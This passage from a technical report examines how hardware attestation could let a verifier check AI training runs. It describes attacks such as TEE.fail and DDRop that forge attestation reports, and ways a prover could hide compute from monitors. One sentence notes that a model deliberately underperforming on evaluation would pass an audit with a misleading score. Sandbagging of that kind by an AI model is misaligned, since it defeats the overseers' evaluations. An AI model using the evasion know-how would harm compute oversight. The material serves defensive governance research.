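The verifier then has to trust the TPM's maker and the first piece of firmware, which begins the measurements. The TPM also receives its hashes over a bus, so a prover with access to the motherboard might start unapproved software while sending the TPM the hashes of approved software. AMD offers a TPM in the processor's firmware, which avoids the exposed bus, but Shang and colleagues note that researchers have extracted protected keys from it by disturbing the voltage.

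A dynamic root of trust reduces the amount of firmware a verifier must trust. Intel and AMD processors provide one through instructions that start a new chain of measurements while the machine is running. The processor resets certain TPM registers, measures a small block of code and then runs it, and that code measures the hypervisor. Ordinary software cannot reset these registers, so tampered start-up firmware could not imitate the result. The verifier relies on the processor maker's implementation of these instructions and must also consider any firmware that keeps special privileges after the new chain begins.

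AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open-source design for a firmware root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. It measures the chip's firmware and signs the result. Because the design is open, a verifier can examine how the component should work. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that a verifier would also have to confirm that an open-source root of trust really controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. Caliptra's measurements cover the chip's firmware, so the verifier would still need measured boot to identify the hypervisor.

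Baker and colleagues warn that in any design where firmware measures itself, malicious firmware could report a false hash. They suggest taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one by one and scanning the memory that holds the first-stage bootloader. This destroys the sampled chips and requires specialised equipment, so it suits a treaty between governments better than a routine audit.

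The approved firmware must also remain in place after start-up. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check this:

- a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off
- a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle without properly signed firmware
- requests for attestation at random times, with too little time allowed to swap the firmware back
- sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, that confirm continuous operation

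### An approved hypervisor

The verifier must also know how the measured hypervisor behaves. The two sides could agree on a hypervisor that starts only listed guests and keeps a signed record of their cores and memory. In the example, the record might show 96 cores for the attested guest, four for the host and 28 idle. The host's operating system would need similar limits, or the prover could run programs there without starting a guest.

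Someone would have to check this software for flaws. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed thought that a hypervisor such as KVM would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. But KVM runs as part of the Linux kernel, so the verifier would have to trust kernel code as well as KVM's own.

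An operating system built only for verification could leave out most drivers and all graphics. That would make it more practical to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification, as programmers did for the small operating system seL4 in 2009. Such a proof takes a lot of work, and it covers the software but not the chip underneath.

The TDX module and AMD's reverse map table already record which guest owns each page, so the chip makers might reduce this burden with new firmware that counts guest-owned pages and includes the total in a signed report. This would reveal the missing 0.5 TB without relying on the hypervisor's figures, but it would not show what the 32 cores were doing.

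### The conflict with confidential computing

Intel and AMD designed confidential virtual machines so that customers do not have to trust the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP leaves a small, explicit set of things to trust, chiefly AMD, its firmware and the company that houses the machine. That company is often the prover. A verifier who relies on an approved hypervisor must also trust the hypervisor, the host's firmware and perhaps a TPM.

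Measuring the hypervisor does not give it access to cloud customers' memory, so they would not necessarily lose protection. The same protection limits what an approved hypervisor can report to the verifier. If the second guest on the example server is confidential, the hypervisor can record that the guest has 32 cores and 0.5 TB of memory, but not what it computes.

The hypervisor would therefore have to check each guest's software before or during launch. On AMD machines, it could collect a signed launch digest for every confidential guest on the server by requesting a report on each one. The firmware fills the 64 bytes of guest data in these reports with zeros, so they can't include a nonce. The verifier would need another way to tell that the reports were recent, such as a TPM signature over the whole list and a fresh nonce.

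The prover could avoid much of this by running one guest per server and giving it nearly all the cores and memory. That would suit servers dedicated to training. A cloud company that rents spare CPU capacity to other customers would lose income and might have to ask those customers to disclose their software. *SoK* criticises the major cloud companies for controlling critical parts of the software that customers must trust. Customers could object to a government-approved hypervisor on the same grounds unless they could confirm for themselves that it could not access their guests.

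### GPUs that accept work only from attested CPUs

The verifier could also restrict what an unattested host can do with the GPUs. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious CPU sends instructions to a compliant AI chip without logging them. On the example server, the prover could shut down the attested guest, turn off confidential mode on the GPUs and use them directly from the host. The verifier would receive no new reports, but the reports from earlier in the day would remain genuine.

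NVIDIA's documented start-up procedure does not prevent this, because the guest checks the GPU but the GPU does not check the guest. A stricter procedure might work as follows:

1. The driver opens a session with the GPU and sends a CPU attestation report that contains a hash of its session key and a nonce from the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware checks the signature, following the certificates to Intel or AMD.
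3. The firmware compares the measurements with a list that the verifier has signed.
4. The GPU accepts commands only within that session, and a reset ends the permission.

The rule would have to apply in every mode, or the prover could avoid it by switching off confidential computing. The GPU would also need current lists of approved software and revoked certificates, and a mistake in either could stop an entire data centre. The verifier would have to trust NVIDIA not to sign firmware that removes the rule. If the GPU checked only the guest's report, the hypervisor would remain unmeasured, so a stronger version of the rule would also require evidence about the host.

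The 32 spare cores could still compute whatever the prover wanted, but their results could reach the GPUs only through the attested guest, whose measured software would determine which were accepted. An approved program that read weight updates from an outside file would let the prover use updates computed on the spare cores, so the verifier would have to examine the program's inputs as well as its hash.

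### Network processors and management controllers

A server has programmable parts besides its CPUs and GPUs. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security company Eclypsium on the components that control a running model. These include firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices, and tampering with any of them could bias the model's results. Eclypsium is concerned with outside attackers, but a prover has easier access to these components than they do.

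In the example server, the network cards matter most because they connect directly to the GPUs and carry gradients between servers. Some data centres also use network processors with their own general-purpose cores, memory and operating system. The baseboard management controller can restart the server and may be able to update its firmware. These devices could carry undeclared traffic or help tampered firmware survive a restart, though none has enough computing power to train a large model.

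SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA's GPUs use to identify themselves, also works for other devices, and some network processors and management controllers can sign measurements of their own firmware. But the combined tokens from Intel and from Kostal and colleagues have no entries for these parts. Encrypting the guest's network traffic protects a cloud customer from the network card, but it does not let a governance verifier determine where the card sends that data or what else it connects to.

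### Checking membership across a cluster

One unattested server in a large training run could exchange data with the other servers without logging it. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips check each other. Each chip would present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that it runs the required software, and would not work with any chip that lacked one. In a cluster of 1,250 servers, if the prover added one without approval, the other 1,249 would reject it.

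They also suggest that a master CPU could keep a list of the cluster's chips and include it in the workload certificate. The verifier could compare this list with its own records to detect any additions or omissions. The master CPU would also have to attest, since a malicious one could supply a false list.

A check at the start would not stop the prover from replacing a server later. Baker and colleagues propose either repeating the challenges from time to time or keeping the connection encrypted, so that a replacement server without the session keys could not continue it. Encryption that only the CPUs controlled would not cover direct traffic between GPUs in different servers, so the GPUs or their network cards would have to take part in the encryption.

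Peer checks apply only to machines that try to join the cluster. A second cluster that never contacts the first would not fail any check, because nobody would ask it for a report. The same is true of a single server that the prover keeps switched off during inspections. Attestation can confirm the machines on a list, but the verifier needs other means to establish that the list is complete.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. Once the verifier knows the total number of chips, it can look for missing work. The software on each chip could store a count of the certificates it has produced, so the prover could not delete one undetected. The verifier could also add up the GPU time recorded in all the certificates. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the prover says the GPUs ran almost continuously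 but the certificates cover only 6.5 million GPU-hours, the missing time is equivalent to nearly 1,000 GPUs running all month.

This method works less well for host CPUs. The same data centre has 160,000 CPU cores, which provide about 115 million core-hours a month, and many of the cores may be idle while the GPUs work. If a quarter of the core-hours are missing from the certificates, the prover may have left those cores idle or run a second guest on every server.

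Baker and colleagues also mention offline licensing, in which an AI chip loses some of its functions unless it regularly sends in its certificates and receives a confirmation. A hidden GPU would then become less useful over time. Extending this to CPUs would be much harder, because the same processors run ordinary servers everywhere and their owners have no reason to accept a licence for AI training. A verifier could more realistically restrict which hosts GPUs will work with, and treat servers without GPUs as a separate and much slower route to evasion.

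## What could a verifier conclude about a training run from an attested host?

If the hardware works as designed and attested software controls every core and every page of memory on the host, the verifier knows from launch measurements which programs started on each server. But a claim about training, such as "this model came from that dataset", also depends on what those programs did and which data they processed, which launch measurements don't establish.

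### Why the hash of a training program settles so little

PyTorch is an open-source library for building and running neural networks. Two servers could start identical guests, with the same kernel and the same version of PyTorch, and produce identical launch measurements. One might then train a 70-billion-parameter model while the other uses a finished model to produce answers, which is called inference. The two jobs differ only in the script that calls PyTorch and the files that script opens.

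The guest could also record the script's hash in an RTMR. But scripts often read their settings from a separate file or the command line, so runs with different settings can have the same script hash. For example, the learning rate scales every change to the weights. A script that trains the model at a learning rate of 0.0001 would leave every weight unchanged at a learning rate of 0, even though the GPUs would still compute gradients and the optimizer would still run.

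Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits, a security company, emphasised gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, closes some of these gaps by putting a commitment to the configuration file in the guest's boot parameters. A small measured program runs first and enforces the file's settings.

Even if the guest hashes the script, the settings and the data, the code may not do what its label suggests. Baker and colleagues describe a program labelled as training that ignores its gradients and overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the dataset. Every hash would be correct, but a model trained elsewhere would look like the product of this run.

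Researchers have long wanted to attest what a program does as well as which program it is. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier proposals to attest a program's higher-level properties and its state while running. Its own system checks whether an AI agent's actions stay within limits derived from the agent's authorised job. A training run consists of vast numbers of similar arithmetic operations, so a useful record would have to describe larger units, such as batches, weights and updates.

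### Recording what went into a run and what came out

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that ties a model to its training data, using Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. Measured software in the guest hashes the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. It then trains the model and hashes the result. A TDX quote binds these hashes to the GPU's attestation result and a fresh challenge. *Laminator* (2024) had done something similar for smaller models inside Intel SGX, without a GPU.

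Large datasets complicate this because they stay on a disk that the hypervisor controls, and training programs usually read them in random order. A hash made at the start would not prove that the disk later returned the same records. The guest therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the results in a multiset hash:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Here d₁ is the first record in the dataset, h is a hash function, and the multiplication uses a number system of fixed size. The order of reading does not affect the product, so a verifier who wanted to know the order would also need the random seed. A record that the program reads twice contributes two factors. If the program requested record 3 and the disk returned record 7, the product would contain h(d₇, 3) instead of h(d₃, 3), and the verifier would notice the mismatch.

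The overhead for training was modest. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for about seven hours. Hashing the records from disk added 24 minutes, but took only about two seconds when the whole dataset fitted in the guest's memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model from disk took 1.4% longer.

Training across many servers is harder to record. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could hash its share of the data and multiply the results, but they leave the problem of dishonest servers to future work. O'Gara and colleagues also list dataset verification in distributed training as an open question, because only some of the GPUs handle the input data. The host is a convenient place to record the data, since its CPUs prepare the batches.

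A hash identifies a dataset without describing its contents, and a developer's secret dataset has no public hash to compare it with. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the data itself inside a protected environment. The verifier's software could compare word frequencies with those of ordinary text, trace a sample of records to their claimed source, or have an AI model look for anything suspicious.

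### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose a fuller protocol that produces a workload certificate for each job. It assumes that both the AI chips and the CPUs have secure boot, and that tampering with secure boot would leave evidence. Approved firmware and operating systems can then enforce the protocol, with or without confidential computing.

1. Declaration. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or network packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code that the prover loads onto the CPUs serves as its own declaration.
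2. Accuracy. The system software examines the code and the data in use to check that the declaration is true.
3. Compliance. The software checks that the model, data and code have the required properties, for example by running a safety evaluation.
4. Completeness. The verifier confirms that the prover has not withheld or deleted any certificates.

The system software can check accuracy and compliance itself or leave this to a program that the verifier runs under confidential computing. It can also sign a log for the verifier to test later on a computer that both sides trust.

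Accuracy is difficult for the system software to check because the files entering a cluster may not be the training data, and the files leaving it may not be the model. A prover could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output or generate training data inside the cluster. The software could instead look for patterns typical of training, such as weights being the cluster's main output at the end. A limited version of such a certificate already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues list reliable checks against deliberate obfuscation as an open research problem.

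A fixed structure would make training code easier to check. Baker and colleagues give this one, in slightly simplified form:

gᵢ = gradient of the error for weights Wᵢ on batch Xᵢ

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The update rule u may use only the gradients, and the verifier can limit it to a short program, such as 10,000 characters of Python. When the verifier reruns part of the training, it sandboxes each function, so the update rule has no access to the batch and cannot copy finished weights out of the dataset. The verifier can also check the gradients with a different program that it knows to be correct. Adam fits this structure, but AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so its rule would need the current weights.

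### Four ways to detect a missing certificate

Baker and colleagues describe four methods, which a verifier could combine:

- Secure storage. Each chip permanently stores its certificates, or a count that can only increase, for example by burning tiny fuses. The system software signs the count together with the verifier's nonce.
- Secure memory. The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory and stays switched on. At start-up, the verifier gives it a password to hold in the same memory. A restart would erase the password, so the chip could no longer return it.
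- Compute accounting. The chip time on all the certificates must add up to the data centre's known capacity. The software would also have to detect overclocking, which lets a chip do more work in the same time.
- Offline licensing. Chips lose some functions unless they receive regular confirmation of their certificates. This could let the verifier shut down a data centre, so Baker and colleagues also suggest a version in which the prover's own chips issue the confirmations while the verifier monitors them.

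On a host, the first two methods would reveal a deleted certificate but not a job that the system software had misclassified as ordinary computing. That mistake is more likely on CPUs, which do many kinds of work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest recognising AI training by the number of accelerators, steady use near peak speed and typical communication patterns. An optimizer update that takes a few seconds on a CPU shows few of these signs. Compute accounting would probably also miss such a small job.

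Baker and colleagues suggest, as one option, running non-AI jobs in AI data centres on CPUs instead of AI chips. This would simplify the checks on GPUs but give the hosts more unrelated work. A stricter rule could require a certificate for every job, AI or not, on a server that contains GPUs.

### An optimizer step on the host

Consider the 70-billion-parameter model again, with its Adam optimizer running on the host of the example server. Applied to this case, the protocol might produce the following records in each training cycle:

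| Stage | Host log | GPU record | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host sends a batch | Hash of the batch | Hash of the batch received | The two hashes |
| Host sends the weights | Hash of the weights | Hash of the weights received | The two hashes |
| GPU returns gradients | Hash of the gradients received | Hash of the gradients sent, GPU time used | The two hashes |
| CPU updates the weights | Update rule, learning rate, hashes of weights and optimizer state before and after | None | Each "before" hash and the previous "after" hash |

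Each entry would also contain the cycle number, the GPU's identifier and the hash of the previous entry. The guest could store the log on disk and record the latest hash in an RTMR or, on an AMD host, in the data it supplies for a report. The recording program could run at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level, where the training software could not tamper with it.

If the prover merged in updates from an undeclared run, the host log would contain gradients that no listed GPU had sent. If the prover altered the weights between cycles, their hash at the start of one cycle would differ from their hash at the end of the previous cycle. For reinforcement learning, the log would also need to include the rewards and a hash of the program that computes them.

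NVIDIA's attestation reports don't include such GPU records, so the company would have to add support for them to its firmware. Until then, the driver could log the transfers, but both records being compared would come from the same guest.

Hashing everything in every cycle would also be slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues' software took 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model with 8 billion parameters, a rate of about 0.55 GB per second. At that speed, hashing the 840 GB of weights and optimizer state would take 25 minutes, while the update takes five to seven seconds. Dividing the work perfectly among the server's 128 cores would reduce the hashing time to 12 seconds, still longer than the update.

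In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a similar log with less overhead. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hash the smaller result. They also rerun a random 1% of updates to check that each follows the declared rule. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long. Their recorder relies on an obfuscated program that they assume the trainer cannot modify. An attested guest could protect this program with hardware instead.

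Random checks are better at finding repeated cheating than a single false update. If the verifier reruns each update with probability p, the chance of missing all of k false updates is:

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each false update has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance that 500 of them all escape detection is 0.7%. But a single false update would escape 99% of the time, and one is enough to replace the whole model. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that need little compute on every part of the run, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

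Running the optimizer on the host makes some of these checks easier. Adam updates each weight separately, so the verifier could select a few thousand weights and recalculate their updates from the logged gradients and optimizer state, without rerunning the model. The log would need a separate hash for each small block of data so that the prover could reveal only the blocks containing the selected weights. Checking the gradients would still mean repeating the GPU's work.

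*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related design for GPUs without confidential computing. A TEE on the CPU holds the model and the optimizer state, sends the gradient calculations to an untrusted GPU, and recalculates a random sample of the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also separates training from checking and divides the computation into blocks that a TEE can verify one at a time. An attested host could use either approach to check GPUs that produce no records of their own.

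### What attestable audits have demonstrated

Attestation can also link a finished model to its test results. In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the auditor's tests on the developer's model, so neither side has to show the other its files. The TEE then publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A user can later confirm that a service runs the model that was tested.

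The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 4 bits per weight and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary CPU cores and $0.12 on the GPU. They estimate that a version using confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

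The UK AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot of safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

These projects tested finished models, so they provide no evidence about how the models were trained. If a training certificate contained the same model hash as an audit, a verifier could connect the two. The audit would still be only as good as its tests. For example, a model that deliberately performed badly during evaluation would receive a genuine certificate for a misleading score.

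### Building on commercial services

Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governance could reuse much of what companies are building for private AI. The argument rests on a series of increasingly difficult problems:

1. Confidential computing. A customer runs its own code on a rented machine and distrusts the operator.
2. A confidential service. The customer uses someone else's code, so somebody also has to review what the code does.
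3. Confidential inference. The service runs an AI model, so the protection must extend to GPUs. The model's owner also wants to keep the weights from the operator and the users.
4. AI governance. A company declares its AI workloads, and an auditor checks that the declarations are accurate, follow the agreed policy and leave nothing out.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for confidential inference. A customer's app requests an attestation report and compares the software with a published version, and an auditor could perform much the same checks. The approved software could also record the computation each job uses and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident public log. Customers will pay for privacy, so companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems an auditor would face.

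Gloria Z also sees limits to this approach. A company gains little by making its service withstand a hostile government, and its staff may neglect updates or replace a hash check with one that checks nothing. AI companies also keep much of their software secret, which makes it harder to confirm that a program came from the reviewed source code. There is no settled way to prove that the declarations are complete, because a server can run unmonitored guests, or to establish trust in the chip makers that control the keys.

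Companies have less commercial reason to attest training than inference. An inference service has outside users who want proof of privacy, and it can run the same program for some time. A company that trains its own model has no such users, and its engineers may change the code often, which could require another review each time.

### The privacy objection

Confidential computing can also hinder a verifier, because the isolation that protects trade secrets from a cloud company could hide a forbidden training run. A verifier outside the guest sees only encrypted memory and traffic.

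Gloria Z proposes putting the monitoring inside the protected environment, as part of the software that the hardware measures. An inference service could pass every request through a safety filter without showing users' conversations to its staff or to an auditor. For training, an approved monitor could compare the optimizer log with the declared data and run the verifier's tests on the weights. The prover would review the monitor's code before giving it access to the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test could release only a few bits, such as a pass or fail result, which would make it hard to leak the weights through the test. The verifier could keep its test questions secret so that the prover could not prepare for them.

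More detailed monitoring creates more opportunities for leaks. Counters that record a processor's activity could help a verifier compare declared work with actual work, but Gloria Z notes that an attack called CounterSEVeillance uses such counters to recover secrets. Hashes can leak information too, because anyone could guess a short settings file by hashing likely versions of it. The guest should therefore mix in a secret random value before hashing the file.

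The program may be harder to keep secret than the data. Gloria Z suggests that weights and users' inputs could stay private because the program only does arithmetic with them, but is less sure that anyone could judge the program without seeing its proprietary parts. In training, these could include the optimizer and the method of selecting data. Baker and colleagues suggest having an AI model inspect the code in a confidential environment, though the verifier would then depend on the model to detect code written to deceive.

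A monitor with access to the guest's memory could also be used for surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues call for limits on how outsiders may obtain information and act on it. One such limit would require both the prover and the verifier to sign every new version of the monitor, so that neither could change it alone.

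## Do the guarantees hold when the party being checked owns the machine?

Certificates, optimizer logs and audits from an attested host provide little assurance if the prover can falsify the host's attestation reports. Cloud customers distrust the host's software, but they rely on the data centre's guards and locks to keep attackers away from the hardware. In governance, the guards work for the prover, so they cannot be relied on to stop it from tampering with the hardware.

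Intel and AMD do not promise protection when the party being checked owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment attached to a server's memory. Intel said the work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

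The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* nevertheless lists "physical attacks" among the things TDX protects against. *Proof of Cloud* helps reconcile the two by distinguishing passive attacks from active ones. Memory encryption defends well against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. Neither company promises protection against someone who connects equipment to a running server, which a prover has years to do.

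A prover also has a stronger motive than a cloud company to attack its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack, which is plausible when the victims are its customers. A prover that wants to hide a training run gains directly from the attack and harms no customer.

A dishonest cloud host attacks a customer's guest to steal data, while a dishonest prover attacks its own guest to make a false report look true. Defences that isolate guests from each other therefore help a verifier less than they help a cloud customer.

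### Secrecy of the attestation keys

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attached less than $1,000 worth of equipment to servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On the Intel machine, which had every security update and Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate", they extracted the key that certifies Intel's TDX reports. On the AMD machine, they extracted a key from a program inside a guest, but not AMD's own attestation key. Both companies treat the attack as out of scope.

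Intel's list of affected processors includes its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 family, which the example server's Xeon 6776P belongs to. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the extraction takes about 15 minutes.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only control of the host's software and firmware. AMD pointed out that the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed, and said its expert saw no need for action. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP, and later generations may not have the same weakness.

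The problem for a verifier is more serious than the reply implies. AMD's attestation key changes with each firmware update, but a prover who has the root secret can derive the key for every version. The prover can then sign a report that claims the newest firmware, whatever the chip is actually running. Shen and Qin add that researchers had already extracted such secrets from three generations of AMD chips, including Milan, by physical means.

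### Memory freshness

TDX and SEV-SNP do not guarantee memory freshness against someone with physical access to the server. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap on current Intel and AMD servers. They used $159 in parts, one brief visit to the machine and control of its software. On TDX, they produced valid attestation reports with a false launch measurement. Intel and AMD had already placed Battering RAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, outside their threat models (The Hacker News, 2025).

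The real TDX module produces the forged report, with a genuine signature, the correct platform identifier, and a fresh nonce. The verifier receives the measurement of an approved guest while a different guest runs.

TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, would not stop an attacker from falsifying the measurement of a guest that the attacker launched. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch another guest into debug mode and read its memory. Cryptographic integrity blocks that kind of interference between guests, so it protects a cloud customer. It gives a governance verifier much less protection, because the prover launches the guest that the verifier wants to check.

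Replaying old optimizer state on the host would probably be much harder, because the published demonstrations changed only small amounts of security data. But a prover who can forge the launch measurement doesn't need to replay old state, because it can run any training program.

Earlier fixes did not last. AMD released firmware to counter BadRAM, an attack from December 2024, but Battering RAM bypassed the fix in 2025 with a device that cost about $50. That device worked only with older DDR4 memory, but SecurityWeek reported that the researchers expected a more advanced version to work with DDR5, and DDRop confirmed this within a year.

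### Correct initialisation

AMD's Secure Processor has to set up the reverse map table, SEV-SNP's record of who owns each page of memory, before any guest starts. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes how a host can leave SEV-SNP's protections incomplete on a recent AMD server, then alter guests' memory or forge their attestation reports. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and a device such as a graphics card. It needs no special equipment, since AI servers already contain GPUs. AMD is fixing the flaw with new firmware.

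The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack on memory succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 processor. It also worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. The researchers consider the two previous generations potentially affected but could not test them. AMD dated its firmware fix August 12 and planned to send the full platform update to server makers in December.

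Unlike TEE.fail and DDRop, Mior breaks a guarantee that AMD makes, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor and hostile boot firmware. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, also corrupted the table during start-up. According to the Mior paper, the fix for Fabricked does not address the flaw that Mior exploits.

Skyfall, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of the hypervisor and leaks data from SEV-SNP guests. In one test, it leaked a disk-encryption key. AMD has released microcode against the attack. *SKYFALL* reports that the same weakness exposes parts of the processor's own protected code. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper claiming that a malicious host can infer data from TDX guests. Intel says carefully written software inside the guest can prevent this.

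Leaks of this kind matter less to a verifier than forged reports do, because the prover usually owns the data. They become important when the guest holds something the prover must not see, such as a verifier's secret test questions or the key that signs the training log.

### Which problems a patch can fix

| Result | Guarantee that failed | What the prover needs | Remedy for existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
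| TEE.fail | Secrecy of keys | Physical access and host software | None; needs new memory encryption hardware |
| EPYC Milan key extraction | Secrecy of keys | Host software and firmware | None for affected chips; needs different processors |
| DDRop | Memory freshness | Brief physical access and host software | Firmware may block some uses; freshness needs new hardware |
| Mior | Correct initialisation | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | Firmware |
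| Skyfall | Confidentiality | Hypervisor | Microcode and firmware |

The entry for DDRop is an inference. The underlying weakness is in the memory encryption engine, which microcode cannot change, but new TDX firmware might make the forged measurement harder to produce by checking its own data more carefully.

Intel also patches its TDX software regularly. A five-month review with Google led to fixes for five vulnerabilities, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*, and Intel (2026) published another high-severity advisory for the TDX module in August. A verifier can respond to flaws like these by requiring a minimum software version and giving the prover a deadline to update.

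Closing some gaps requires changing what the guest measures. Shen and Qin describe BadAML, an attack in which a malicious host runs code inside the guest's kernel by supplying hardware configuration tables that the launch measurement leaves out. The essay on permissionless TEEs notes that TDX's virtual firmware can record these tables in RTMR 0 if the operator configures it correctly. A verifier should therefore ask for that configuration and for reference values to compare the measurements against.

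Hardware flaws last as long as the hardware, and TEE.fail will also affect the example server's successor, which has the same Xeons.

### One compromised CPU and one compromised GPU

With the key from one Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign any TDX report they liked, on any computer and without TDX protection. They ran AI software outside a trusted execution environment while it passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks. The forged CPU evidence made another computer's genuine GPU report look like their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU.

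The researchers told SecurityWeek that this works because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The harm from a compromised CPU is therefore much greater than the harm from a compromised GPU, as the example server shows:

| | Key of one GPU | Key of the server's CPU platform |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover can forge | Reports from that GPU | Reports from any guest on that platform |
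| Hardware affected | One of eight GPUs | Both CPUs, 2 TB of memory and the link to all eight GPUs |
| Evidence the verifier loses | That GPU's firmware and settings | The guest's software, its training log and its connection to the GPUs |
| Evidence that remains | The guest's measurements and the other seven GPUs' reports | Genuine GPU reports that may belong to another machine or job |

A GPU's key is also probably harder to extract by these methods, because the GPU's memory sits in the same package as the chip, while the host's memory modules plug into sockets on the motherboard. Bringing the host inside the governance boundary therefore makes the verifier depend heavily on the part of the server that is easier to attack.

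The number of machines a prover can fake with one stolen key depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts any valid TDX report, one key can forge reports for an entire data centre of unprotected machines. If the verifier expects reports from 1,250 listed platforms, the prover needs a separate key for each platform it wants to fake. At 15 minutes per server, one set of equipment could extract all 1,250 keys in about 13 days of continuous work, not counting the time to open the servers and connect the equipment. Extracting the keys of only 100 servers, which hold 800 GPUs in total, would take about 25 hours.

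### Revoking keys and approving machines

Chip makers can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject its signatures. Baker and colleagues point out that revocation is common in cryptographic systems and prevents a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. However, someone must first discover the theft. A cloud company that finds an intruder's device has good reason to tell Intel, but a prover that extracted its own key will not report the theft.

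Intel could instead revoke the certificates of every machine open to this attack. This would affect every TDX-capable Xeon since the fourth generation and leave customers without attestation. A security update would be less disruptive. It would give each server a new certification key, because Intel derives the key partly from the platform's security version, but the prover could extract the new key too.

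Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular CPUs that are known to be in physically secure places. Blockchain networks have tested this idea in practice. Some of them let strangers join with their own servers, so the machine's owner is a possible attacker, as in governance. Their engineers had relied most on attestation from untrusted owners, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

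A list of approved CPUs has the same value to a governance verifier only if the machines on it are secure. Otherwise, the prover can extract keys from approved machines while those machines stay on the list.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular platform. A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates old endorsements. An inspector could supervise such a reset, endorse the new identifier and seal the server. Reports signed under the old identity would then fail the check. According to the essay, Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

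### Proof of Cloud and location checks

*Proof of Cloud* ties a guest's TDX quote to a TPM that the cloud company has certified, so that a customer can tell that the guest runs in that company's data centre. The design relies on the company's good conduct for protection against physical attack, so the certificate adds nothing when the company is the prover. The design could help if the prover rents its servers from an independent company that the verifier trusts and that no government is pressing to cooperate with the prover.

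The second effort is a registry run by an alliance of companies. Its plan has three levels: human witnesses who confirm that a provider controls a particular machine, the TPM method described above, and continuous monitoring. According to the essay, only the witnesses are in operation, and checking every CPU by hand does not scale to an open network. Hand checks are less of an obstacle for a treaty covering a limited number of large data centres, where the witnesses would in effect be inspectors.

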